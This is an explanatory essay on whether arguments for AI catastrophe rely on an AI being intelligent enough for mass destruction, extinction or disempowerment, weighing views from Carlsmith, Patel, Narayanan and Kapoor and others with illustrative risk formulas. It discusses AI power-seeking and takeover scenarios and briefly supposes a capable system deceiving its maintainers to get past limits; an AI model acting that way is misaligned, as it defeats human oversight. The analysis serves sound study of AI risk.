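# Does the case for AI catastrophe depend on a level of intelligence that is enough for mass destruction?

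## The claim in dispute

Some researchers and writers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day kill an enormous number of people, cause human extinction, or permanently end human control of the future. Any such argument includes the claim that some AI system would be capable of doing this. Proponents usually attribute that capability to the system's intelligence, and critics doubt that intelligence can explain so much.

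Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in a 2026 essay titled *2023* that many AI safety advocates treat superintelligence as able to "do anything". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans, and groups of humans, in practically every cognitive task. Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, replied that far less than superintelligence would be enough for mass destruction. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander had much the same dispute that autumn. Pinker objected that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that extends up to omniscience. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that he needs to assume only that models keep getting more intelligent and at some point pass human beings. They still disagreed in late November, when Pinker published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which partly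 concerns the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

### The argument in premises

Without its scenarios, the argument under attack looks like this:

1. AI will reach some level of capability, L.
2. An AI at level L could cause mass destruction.
3. Such an AI may come to act toward that end, on its own account or because people direct it to.
4. So catastrophe is a serious possibility.

Capability here means what a system can do under stated conditions and with stated tools. It comes in degrees and may differ by domain. The dispute is over line 2, the sufficiency premise.

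An attack on another line is easy to mistake for an attack on this one. The computer scientist Cal Newport says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. He is denying line 1, with L set at superintelligence. Ball grants line 1 even for a very high L. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he called some form of superintelligence very likely within twenty years, but he denies that such a system could take over the world, however smart it was. Unlike Newport, he would not have to change his mind if a laboratory built a plainly superhuman system tomorrow.

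Some versions of the argument make the sufficiency premise true by definition. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026) reduces the case to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It defines "extremely powerful" systems as those with the kind of capabilities it takes to threaten humanity's survival. L is then whatever level turns out to be enough for this, so nobody can coherently deny that an AI at L could do it. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues count even "relatively low-powered AIs" as powerful enough if they bring about human extinction over hundreds of years.

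This is a legitimate way to set up the argument, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Ball could accept the definition and still say that no AI, however intelligent, will be extremely powerful in that sense.

### Three versions of the sufficiency premise

The claim that AI will be intelligent enough to destroy us has three possible meanings, and some are much easier to refute than others.

The specific-threshold claim names the level, as in "An AI that does science as well as human scientists is enough to destroy humanity." *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* makes a similar claim. It sets the level at "STEM-level AGI", roughly an AI that can reason about the hard sciences as well as people can, and predicts that humanity will very likely destroy itself within five years of inventing it. Critics tend to argue against a version that sets a higher level. *Is the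 argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, by two philosophers, reconstructs the case from the claim that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

The existence claim does not specify a level of intelligence. Someone can believe that people will build an AI this century that could overpower humanity without knowing how intelligent it will have to be. The philosopher Leonard Dung opens *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* with a premise of this type, that it is practically possible to build AI systems capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. He supports it by citing the speed of recent progress and the level that current systems have already reached.

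The graded claim is that the chance of catastrophe rises with capability, without any threshold, and becomes too large to ignore somewhere in the range AI will reach. A proponent might say, "Each new generation of models makes a successful attack a little likelier, and within ten years the odds will be worse than we'd accept from a nuclear power station." Many AI leaders and researchers seem to hold a similar view. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports their belief that doom becomes increasingly likely with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks.

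Showing that a human-level scientist would not be enough refutes the specific-threshold claim for that level but not the existence claim, because some higher level might be enough. To refute the existence claim, a critic has to show that no level AI will ever reach is enough. Ball's "no matter how smart" is therefore the right sort of objection to it, whether or not he is correct, while finding flaws in one scenario is not. To refute the graded claim, a critic must show that the chance of catastrophe stays negligible at every level. The weaker claims are harder to refute but less useful, since someone who accepts only the existence claim does not know at what level AI becomes dangerous.

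Published arguments do not always sort neatly. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, that understand what they could gain from power over people, and that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
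2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems of this sort that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but which look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power with large effects, on the order of more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of that power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
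6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith names a level of intelligence in his opening premise, but he does not claim that reaching it is enough for catastrophe. Whether the problem grows to affect everyone is a separate step with its own probability. He put the probability of all the steps together at about 5 percent in 2021 and above 10 percent a year later.

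### What is enough, what is needed, and what would happen

A level of intelligence is sufficient for an outcome if an actor at that level could cause it, in a given world and with given resources. The necessary level is the lowest sufficient one. The claim that a superintelligence could destroy us is only about sufficiency. We would have a reason to worry less before one exists only if superintelligence were also necessary, meaning that nothing less intelligent could destroy us.

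The words about world and resources are needed because L depends on both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats a system's effective power as depending on its cognitive abilities, its autonomy, its resources, the authority people have delegated to it, its coordination with other actors, and the institutions around it. Any single figure for L applies only when the factors other than cognitive ability are fixed.

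Even if catastrophe does not require superintelligence, it does not follow that something weaker would be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki answer the objection that superintelligence is required by arguing that a system can occupy a consequential role without outperforming people in every domain. They concede that this does not demonstrate that moderately capable systems could bring about an existential outcome. Cappelen and colleagues describe a possible example, in which millions of human-level AIs control weapons systems and large parts of the economy. If that would be enough, superintelligence is not necessary. But the case is imagined, and much of its danger comes from the control people have already given the AIs.

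A reader commenting on Ball's essay proposes a necessary level of ability. The commenter thinks AI takeover or extinction is unlikely as long as AIs cannot do every economically relevant task, including building the machines that print advanced computer chips, because AIs that got rid of people could not then keep themselves running. This requirement is far below the feats of prediction that Ball argues against. It applies only to an AI that needs to outlast its victims, and not to a group of people who want to commit mass murder and have an AI to help them.

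The sufficiency premise is only about what an AI could do if it, or somebody using it, attempted mass destruction. Whether anyone would make the attempt is a separate question, which line 3 addresses. Nuclear-armed states, for example, have long been able to kill hundreds of millions of people and have not done so. The philosopher Rory Svarc made a similar point against *AI Survival Stories*, arguing that states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another, so a conflict of goals between AIs and people need not end in destruction either. Cappelen and colleagues were sympathetic but replied that deterrence keeps the peace among states, that it depends on the two sides having roughly comparable power, and that people may have no way to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are.

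Reassurances about AI come in both forms, often side by side. Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that today's systems can't cause a loss of human control, and adds that experts generally agree current chatbots are not plotting to end the world. Only the report's finding is evidence about the sufficiency premise, because a system could be capable of ending the world without plotting to do so.

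### Three different outcomes

So far "catastrophe" has covered three outcomes. Mass destruction means very many deaths. Extinction means the death of all humans. Disempowerment means the permanent loss of human control over the future.

Suppose an AI can guide a competent group through making and releasing one dangerous pathogen, and the resulting epidemic kills fifty million people. That AI is intelligent enough for mass destruction but may be far from intelligent enough for extinction. To kill everyone, the disease would have to reach remote islands and ships at sea, and keep killing after survivors had learned how it spreads and isolated themselves. The epidemic might not disempower humanity either, since governments and armies can survive fifty million deaths. An AI with no weapon might end up in control because people had come to rely on it to make decisions and could no longer take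 that role back.

Two people could agree on every fact about an AI with the skill of an expert virologist and still disagree about whether that skill is "enough". One says it is, thinking of fifty million deaths, while the other says it is nowhere near enough because somebody always survives.

Evidence on extinction in particular supports the second speaker. A scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing all humans would not be so easy. RAND's report of May 2025 looked at nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. In passages that The Sociable quotes, the report concluded that extinction would not be plausible unless some actor intended it, and that even such an actor would have to overcome "significant constraints". The report also said that a capable adversary might combine several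 methods. These findings offer little reassurance about mass destruction, which requires killing far fewer people.

Sienicki and Sienicki put the gap into a formula. They distinguish three permanent endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that people can never reverse, and permanent disempowerment. Let P(C) be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and let Q be the probability that humanity, given such a catastrophe, still avoids all three endpoints. The probability of ending up at one of them by way of catastrophe is then

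P(C) × (1 − Q).

With illustrative values of 10 percent for P(C) and 95 percent for Q, the result is 0.5 percent. Someone could therefore consistently be quite alarmed about the catastrophe and fairly calm about the endpoints. A separate term covers endpoints that humanity reaches without a catastrophe, for instance by slowly delegating decisions until it cannot reclaim them. The three outcomes are therefore not stages of a single progression. Depending on how much people hand over, disempowerment might require a more intelligent system than mass murder does, or a less intelligent one.

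Disempowerment is the vaguest of the three. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the philosopher Adam Bales found three notions of it that these arguments might rely on, many of which could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's version requires that nearly all of humanity be permanently disempowered. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, from a loss of control, in which AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. They count only the loss of autonomy as existential.

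Public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings about doomsday, mostly ignore all this. Axios notes that some people use doom to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. It then lists several people's estimates, including 10 to 20 percent from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's range is for "a catastrophic outcome", while Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives Hinton's similar range as the chance of AI wiping out humanity. The essay *Varieties of doom* reports that its author used to give 12 percent in private conversation, with the caveat that the word "doom" combined several different concepts.

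Ball's views show how much the choice of outcome matters. He thinks an AI takeover would fail, but that malicious use of AI may be catastrophic, and he told Wiblin that AI-aided bioweapons research is "a real threat model, obviously". He is far from the people he criticises on disempowerment and extinction, but much closer to them on mass destruction than the title of his anti-doom essay suggests.

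### What hangs on the answer

The answer determines when precautions should begin. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence is arriving, and Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported. If a given catastrophe requires superintelligence, the ban would come in time. If a lower level of intelligence is enough, the ban alone would come too late, and preventing the catastrophe would depend on the pause. If no level is enough, as Ball holds for takeover, the risk of that catastrophe gives little reason for either measure.

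The difference between mass destruction and extinction also affects what follows from doubting that superintelligence will ever exist. Newport doubts the laboratories can build it but still thinks the pursuit can do harm. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of the whole p(doom) discussion and of the idea that AI is about to act on motives of its own, yet it holds that governments, criminals and others could use AI "to do terrible damage". Doubting superintelligence may therefore change very little for a reader who fears mass destruction, but a reader who fears extinction, and thinks only superintelligence could cause it, could reasonably stop worrying.

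## What "intelligence" means in this argument

If "intelligent" means good at achieving any goal in any environment, then "a sufficiently intelligent AI could destroy humanity" is close to a tautology. Destroying humanity is a goal, so an AI with enough of this ability could achieve it more or less by definition. If "intelligent" instead means good at finding patterns, which is roughly how Ball uses the word, or at handling abstract ideas, then the claim is a bold prediction, which might be false, that a mental skill would turn into control over laboratories, weapons and people.

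The meaning of "intelligence" determines which line of the argument needs evidence. If it means the ability to achieve goals, the sufficiency premise needs almost no support, but line 1 becomes a very strong claim, because an AI that has reached L can by definition already achieve its goals. If it means skill with patterns, line 1 is easier to support because test results bear on it directly, but the sufficiency premise needs evidence.

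An argument goes wrong when it switches between these two meanings of "intelligence". Someone might say, "Models keep getting better at mathematics, so they are getting more intelligent. Intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals. So models are getting closer to being able to defeat us." The first sentence is about skill with patterns and the second is about achieving goals, but the argument doesn't connect them.

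### Legg and Hutter's measure

The goal-achieving definition has a precise form. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what expert definitions of human intelligence have in common and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula that gives any agent a single score:

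Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed, done and earned so far, and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The reward is a number that tells the agent how good its situation is, so the environment also sets the goal.
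- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

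Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a small game. Someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count of the results and adjusts the guess will do better than one who doesn't, and this learning raises the player's score under the formula.

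The term 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment. It halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment, so one that takes 10 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data.

The resulting score favours breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in one rather complex environment and badly everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked after which observations would score higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment. Nobody can calculate an exact score for any real system, though, because researchers can only approximate K, which is not computable.

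*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This matters here because an AI catastrophe would happen in our world, and under Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent's performance in our world makes almost no difference to its score. The weights favor environments that short programs can describe, and ours presumably takes a very long one.

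The formula also leaves out the agent's starting resources and authority. π is only a rule for choosing actions. Money, passwords, robot arms, an army and the obedience of other people are all part of μ. The same rule will earn very different rewards in a president's office and in a locked cell, but its universal intelligence is the same.

Even a perfect score on Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence would not guarantee power. Legg and Hutter show that the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward and that no real computer could run. But a perfect chess player who takes over a hopeless position will lose to a competent opponent, and in some environments no sequence of actions earns much reward. On this measure, "enough intelligence brings power" is therefore not true by definition. It holds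 only if our world contains a route from the AI's starting point to power that a good enough agent could find.

### Patel and the Stalin problem

Most people who use the goal-achieving definition don't have the formula in mind. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls giving the definition in conversation and being asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He then considers a narrower definition, skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. This avoids the absurd result, but Patel notes that the people with the most of this skill, such as physicists, are not the ones running the world.

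Legg and Hutter have an answer to the Stalin case. Stalin got his way in one environment, where he commanded a ruling party and a secret police, but their measure would test his way of choosing actions in every environment, and most have no party to command. They also distinguish acting intelligently from succeeding. In one of their examples, a questioner gives the player a ten-dollar note for each "yes", but will shoot the player for saying "yes" in the thirteenth round. A player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and live, which Legg and Hutter call "dumb luck". They also noticed an absurdity like Patel's in the study of animals, where bacteria might count as the most intelligent life on earth if the test were survival or number of offspring.

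The charge of circularity therefore holds for the loose definition, which judges intelligence by what someone has actually achieved, but not for the formal one. However, proponents who use the formal definition cannot say that a very intelligent AI would have power by definition, so they need evidence about how agents get power in our world.

Patel offers some evidence on the other side. He thinks people's intuitions come from games like Go and Diplomacy, which isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He argues that real power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he argues that developers make models smarter by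 training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that getting better at those tasks is not strongly correlated with power.

Readers of Patel's blog objected, and one asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, then intelligence is a strong input to power, even though charisma, ambition and a taste for risk also matter. This seems right, but the comparison also covers only humans, who differ from one another in intelligence much less than they all differ from chimpanzees. A weak correlation between intelligence and power within that narrow range is poor evidence about whether a system far outside it would gain power.

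Even if Patel is completely right about Trump and Stalin, he has given a reason to doubt that intelligence is enough for taking control, but not much reason to doubt that it could be enough for mass destruction. To rule a country, an AI would need a great many people to do what it wanted, and rulers usually manage that through authority and trust. A small group trying to cause an epidemic would not need anyone to regard it as legitimate.

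### Is one AI more like a person or a society?

Patel does think intelligence is useful, but more to groups than to individuals. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he says that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. He attributes this to the benefits that one person's intelligence has for others, since smarter societies cooperate more, save more, and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire. The national correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because rich countries can also afford the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores. Patel concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways,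 and that no single AI will outthink the world.

One reply is that a single AI is already a group, because it can run as many copies at once. Another reader of Patel's blog pointed out that these copies can share what they have learned far more easily than people can. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay imagined thousands of nearly identical instances pursuing a common goal, each with a great physicist's grasp of theory and Trump's feel for people. If intelligence benefits groups, an AI like this would get the benefit that Trevithick did not.

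Thousands of copies of one model would resemble a large and unusually harmonious workforce more than a country. Copies that shared a goal would have an advantage over a society because they could exchange work without bargaining over pay or credit, though copies with different instructions might not share one. But they would all have the same gaps and make the same mistakes, while Britain had people who could do what Trevithick couldn't. Britain also had coal, ports, courts and a navy, which copies on rented servers would have to buy, steal or persuade somebody to hand over.

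The reply therefore defeats Patel's argument from individuals but not his argument from authority. His own forecast weakens the argument from authority, however, because firms have money, contracts and legal rights, so automated firms that outcompeted everyone else would hold much of the authority that a clever mind in isolation lacks. The reader who raised the point about copies agreed that AI collectives are the right model and added that this should reassure nobody. Someone worried about permanent disempowerment could read Patel's forecast as a description of how it might happen.

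### Capability and power in "AI as Normal Technology"

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they say that relying on the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence has clouded people's reasoning about advanced AI, and they split intelligence into capability and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They think power is what matters for AI's effects, and that a system can become more capable without becoming more powerful.

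*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a newsletter essay, uses one of Narayanan and Kapoor's diagrams to explain why the distinction between capability and power matters for safety. People who expect superintelligence more or less equate a more capable model with a more powerful one, so they ask how anybody could keep control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume that capability brings power, and they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. On a podcast episode summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Kapoor argued that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power in the real world.

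Doing well on a test is also different from doing useful work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that AI can pass the bar exam, but that lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions. Test scores are therefore an unreliable measure of an AI's capability, let alone its power.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. They write that much of what limits an AI system's power is, "and should be", outside the system. An AI could not remove such limits by improving its own design. They think reaching capability thresholds is necessary for transformative effects on the world but not always sufficient. They call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

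Narayanan and Kapoor take this view partly because they think people's abilities come from their mastery of tools, including AI, and not from biology, so an advance in AI often makes people more able as well. Scott Alexander had objected that there was no reason for evolution on the savanna to make people as good as possible at something like forecasting. They replied that he was still treating human ability as biological. For the argument about catastrophe, it does seem fairer to compare AI with people who have tools, since people defending themselves against a dangerous AI would have other AIs to help them. But this comparison is reassuring only if those other AIs reliably work for the defenders.

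They are right that capability is different from power, which is why L depends on resources as well as ability. But by writing "and should be," they concede that the external limits are partly a matter of choice. A company can remove some of these limits tomorrow by giving its AI agents bank accounts and administrator passwords. A capable system might get past others by deceiving the people who maintain them. The distinction doesn't settle how hard it would be to get from capability to power, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

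Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. Because an agent's performance generally changes with its context, they attribute intelligence to the agent together with that context, which may include other agents, language and technology. On their view, nobody can fully say how intelligent a model is without saying where it is and what it is working with. By the same definition, Stalin in the Kremlin was a more intelligent system than Stalin in exile. That sounds odd, but the definition would stop anyone from inferring what an AI could do in the world from what it did in a test.

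### Is capability one quantity?

The discussion so far has treated capability as something an AI has more or less of. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that general intelligence works like this. They accept a definition much like Legg and Hutter's, adding only that the agent achieves its goals by using information, but they see no non-arbitrary way to reduce this ability to a single number. Someone could list every type of cognitive task, weight each one by importance, and combine a system's results into a score. One such model might give the system a 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would use different weights and give a very different score. Legg and Hutter's formula produces a single number only because they chose to weight environments by simplicity.

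Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. Even where it is strong, it may make errors that few humans would make. They conclude that a silly mistake does not by itself prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, nor does an excellent IQ score prove that it has broad abilities. Critics of the catastrophe argument often cite such mistakes, while its proponents often cite such scores.

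One proposal from an online discussion of AI takeover splits capability into three parts:

- Technical skill is the ability to design new technologies, such as an engineered plague, or to hack into defended computer systems.
- Competence is the ability to make plans in complicated situations, carry them out, and adapt when something goes wrong.
- Overconfidence is how far the system overestimates its own competence.

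An AI with great technical skill and little competence might design a deadly virus, try to order the materials from a company that screens its customers, and not know what to do when the company refused. An AI with great competence and no technical skill would have to work with existing technology. Under the proposal, it might still be able to take over if its surroundings were automated enough, for instance if a factory built armed drones without human workers. The two AIs therefore can't be ranked by how dangerous they are without considering the world they are in.

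Overconfidence differs from the others because it makes an attempt more likely without helping it succeed. It therefore belongs with line 3 of the argument, which is about whether an AI would act. A newly trained system would have little experience from which to judge its own competence. It might also conclude that it would have no later chance, and act despite poor odds.

Uneven abilities also make averages misleading. Suppose a plan has four steps that require different abilities, and success at each step is independent of the others. One AI has a 95 percent chance of success at three of the steps and a 10 percent chance at the fourth. Its average is about 74 percent, but it completes the whole plan less than 9 percent of the time. An AI with a 60 percent chance at every step has a lower average but completes the plan about 13 percent of the time. If a human accomplice who is 90 percent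 reliable takes over the first AI's worst step, the plan's chance of success rises to about 77 percent, even though the AI has not improved.

If one system is better than another at every task, it has a higher level of intelligence. Otherwise, which system ranks higher can depend on how much weight each task gets. Superintelligence, as usually defined, nearly avoids this problem because it means outperforming people at "practically every cognitive task", though "practically" leaves room for a weakness that matters. "Human-level AI" is more ambiguous. A system might match people on average by being very good at chemistry and very bad at running a project, or the reverse, and these two systems could pose quite different dangers.

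The sufficiency premise can still hold despite this if L stands for the set of all ability profiles that would be enough for a given outcome, in a given world and with given resources. Some profiles will be heavy on technical skill and others on planning, and there may be no single lowest one. The existence claim is then that AI will someday have one of these profiles, which makes sense without a single scale. A specific-threshold claim has to specify which abilities are involved. The prediction about "STEM-level AGI" does this better than any claim about human-level AI, because it specifies reasoning about the hard sciences, but it doesn't specify how well the system would deal with a supplier who became suspicious.

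## Whether the argument needs a known bar or only a rising probability

Nobody knows which abilities, at what level, would be enough for mass destruction. Critics often object that if proponents can't say how much intelligence is enough, there is no reason to believe that some AI will have it.

But people often act sensibly on limits they don't know. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what load would collapse an old bridge still knows that a forty-tonne truck is more likely to do it than a car, and may close the bridge to trucks. Proponents of the graded claim reason about AI in the same way. To assess this reasoning, we can again simplify capability to a single number, since the logic is the same for a set of ability profiles.

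### The risk curve

Let T be the necessary level of capability for a given outcome, that is, the lowest one that is enough. T may be perfectly sharp, so that an AI just below it always fails and an AI at or above it always succeeds. But since we don't know where T is, we can only give a probability that a system of capability c has reached it:

p(c) = P(T ≤ c)

The risk curve gives the probability that a system with capability c clears the bar for mass destruction. It never falls as c rises, because a more capable system clears every bar that a less capable one does. It can rise smoothly even though the bar is sharp, because we are uncertain where the bar is.

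The total risk also depends on what people build and on whether anyone attempts mass destruction:

Risk = Σ B(c) × A(c) × p(c), summed over every level c that people may build.

- B(c) is the probability that c is the highest level people build. Counting only the highest level keeps the sum from counting the same bar again each time a stronger system clears it.
- A(c) is the probability that an AI at that level, or somebody using it, makes a harmful attempt.
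- p(c) is the probability that the attempt succeeds.

These correspond to lines 1, 3 and 2 of the argument set out at the start. Multiplying them assumes that an attempt is equally likely whether or not the system is capable enough. A cautious AI might wait until it expected to win, in which case A(c) should be the chance of an attempt by a system that has reached T.

Suppose we measure capability on an invented scale, which is unrelated to IQ despite the similar numbers. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that no level of capability would ever be enough. If some level is enough, our uncertainty about T follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which puts T between 85 and 115 about two times in three. The chance of a harmful attempt is 10 percent at every level.

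If the most capable AI ever built is at 100, half of the bell curve lies at or below it. So p(100) is half of 50 percent, or 25 percent, and the risk is a tenth of that, or 2.5 percent. At 85, only about 16 percent of the curve lies at or below the system, and the risk is about 0.8 percent. At 115, it is about 4.2 percent. The risk cannot exceed 5 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that no level is enough.

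If we don't know what level of AI people will build, we can average the risk at each level, weighted by the chance that progress stops there. With a 50 percent chance that progress stops at 85, a 30 percent chance at 100 and a 20 percent chance at 115, the total risk is about 2 percent.

This example doesn't assume a known bar. Someone with these beliefs thinks it as likely as not that no amount of intelligence would be enough for mass destruction. They would still see a risk of nearly one in a hundred from a system at 85, which is well below their best guess for T.

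Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Risk at c = 85 | Risk at c = 100 | Risk at c = 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Chance of an attempt: 1% | 0.08% | 0.25% | 0.42% |
| Chance of an attempt: 50% | 4.0% | 12.5% | 21% |
| Chance that no level is enough: 0% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| Chance that no level is enough: 90% | 0.16% | 0.5% | 0.84% |
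| Mean of T: 70 | 4.2% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Mean of T: 130 | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.8% |
| Standard deviation of T: 5 | 0.007% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Standard deviation of T: 30 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |

Changing the chance of an attempt can raise the risk the most, because that chance starts at only 10 percent and the risk is proportional to it. The largest reduction can come from a higher bar, since raising its mean by 30 points cuts the risk from a system at 85 by a factor of more than 100.

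The last two rows are less intuitive. Greater uncertainty about where the bar is makes systems below the best guess look more dangerous and systems above it look less dangerous. Someone who feels safe because today's AI seems far below the bar therefore needs to be fairly sure where the bar is. A critic who says "We have no idea how much intelligence would be enough" is giving a reason to worry more about systems below the best guess.

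### A thousand attempts

Suppose a thousand groups each use the same AI to try to start a deadly epidemic, and each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success. How likely is it that at least one succeeds?

Suppose 1,000 groups each use an AI to try to start an epidemic, and we give each a 0.1 percent chance of success. If that figure reflects luck, such as whether a culture grows or a courier gets caught, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. But luck may play no part, and the 0.1 percent may be how likely we think the AI is to be good enough for the job. Then either every group succeeds or every group fails, and the chance of an epidemic stays at 0.1 percent however many groups try.

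Real cases probably involve both luck and ignorance about how capable the AI is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the AI is good enough to give each group a 1 percent chance of success, and a 90 percent chance that it is no use. A single attempt again has a 0.1 percent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is about 10 percent.

We should also draw different conclusions from failed attempts in each case. If success depends only on a fixed bar, one serious attempt that fails shows that the AI is below it. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding by pure luck, we should expect a hundred failures in a row, and they don't make the next nine hundred attempts any less risky. In the mixed case, a hundred failures reduce the chance that the AI is good enough from 10 percent to about 4 percent.

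Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the difference between luck and ignorance with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Those three faces alone suggest a one in three chance of rolling a star. Across all six faces, the evidence supports a chance of at least one in six, which Lohn calls Belief, because one face is known to have a star. It allows a chance of up to four in six, which he calls Plausibility, because the three unseen faces could also have stars. The gap between the two comes entirely from not having seen those faces. Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about existential risk from AI is mostly of this sort.

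If he is right, it is a mistake to compound somebody's estimate of the danger from a given AI over thousands of uses, as if each use carried an independent risk. But a more capable AI may clear a bar that its predecessor missed. In the invented example, if luck plays no part, a thousand attempts with a system at 85 have about an 8 percent chance of producing a catastrophe, the same as one attempt. A single attempt with a system at 115 has a 42 percent chance.

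### What the graded claim still assumes

The claim that the probability of catastrophe rises with capability is almost empty by itself. By definition p(c) can't fall, and even a rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred million would make the claim true. The graded claim is worth arguing about only because it adds that the risk becomes too large to ignore within the range of capability AI will reach. For that to be true, p(c) must rise well above zero somewhere in that range.

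A rising probability might not be enough to justify concern. If we move the mean of T in the example to 175, the risk from a system at 115 is less than one in 500,000. Someone who believed the mean was that high could accept the formula and still not worry about such a system.

So a critic who attacks the graded claim through the sufficiency premise has to argue either that no amount of intelligence would be enough, as Ball holds for takeover, or that the bar is far above anything people will ever build. Both claims are empirical and need evidence, just as the proponent's does. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* is one possible source. It points out that machines can't outperform people at tic-tac-toe and that nobody knows how much room for improvement there is in strategically important tasks.

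The fact that nobody has specified how much intelligence is enough for mass destruction doesn't show that the probability of catastrophe stays low as intelligence rises. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, writes, "Whether the argument goes through is a quantitative question, not an analytical one." The answer depends on how many badly motivated AIs there are, how much more intelligent they are than everyone else, and how easily they can cause destruction.

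The lack of a known bar is a much stronger objection to people who are nearly certain of doom. For the formula to give a 95 percent risk from a single level of AI, its three factors would have to average over 98 percent. Being 98 percent sure that a system has reached T requires knowing a good deal about where T is, far more than someone needs to know to put the risk at 5 percent.

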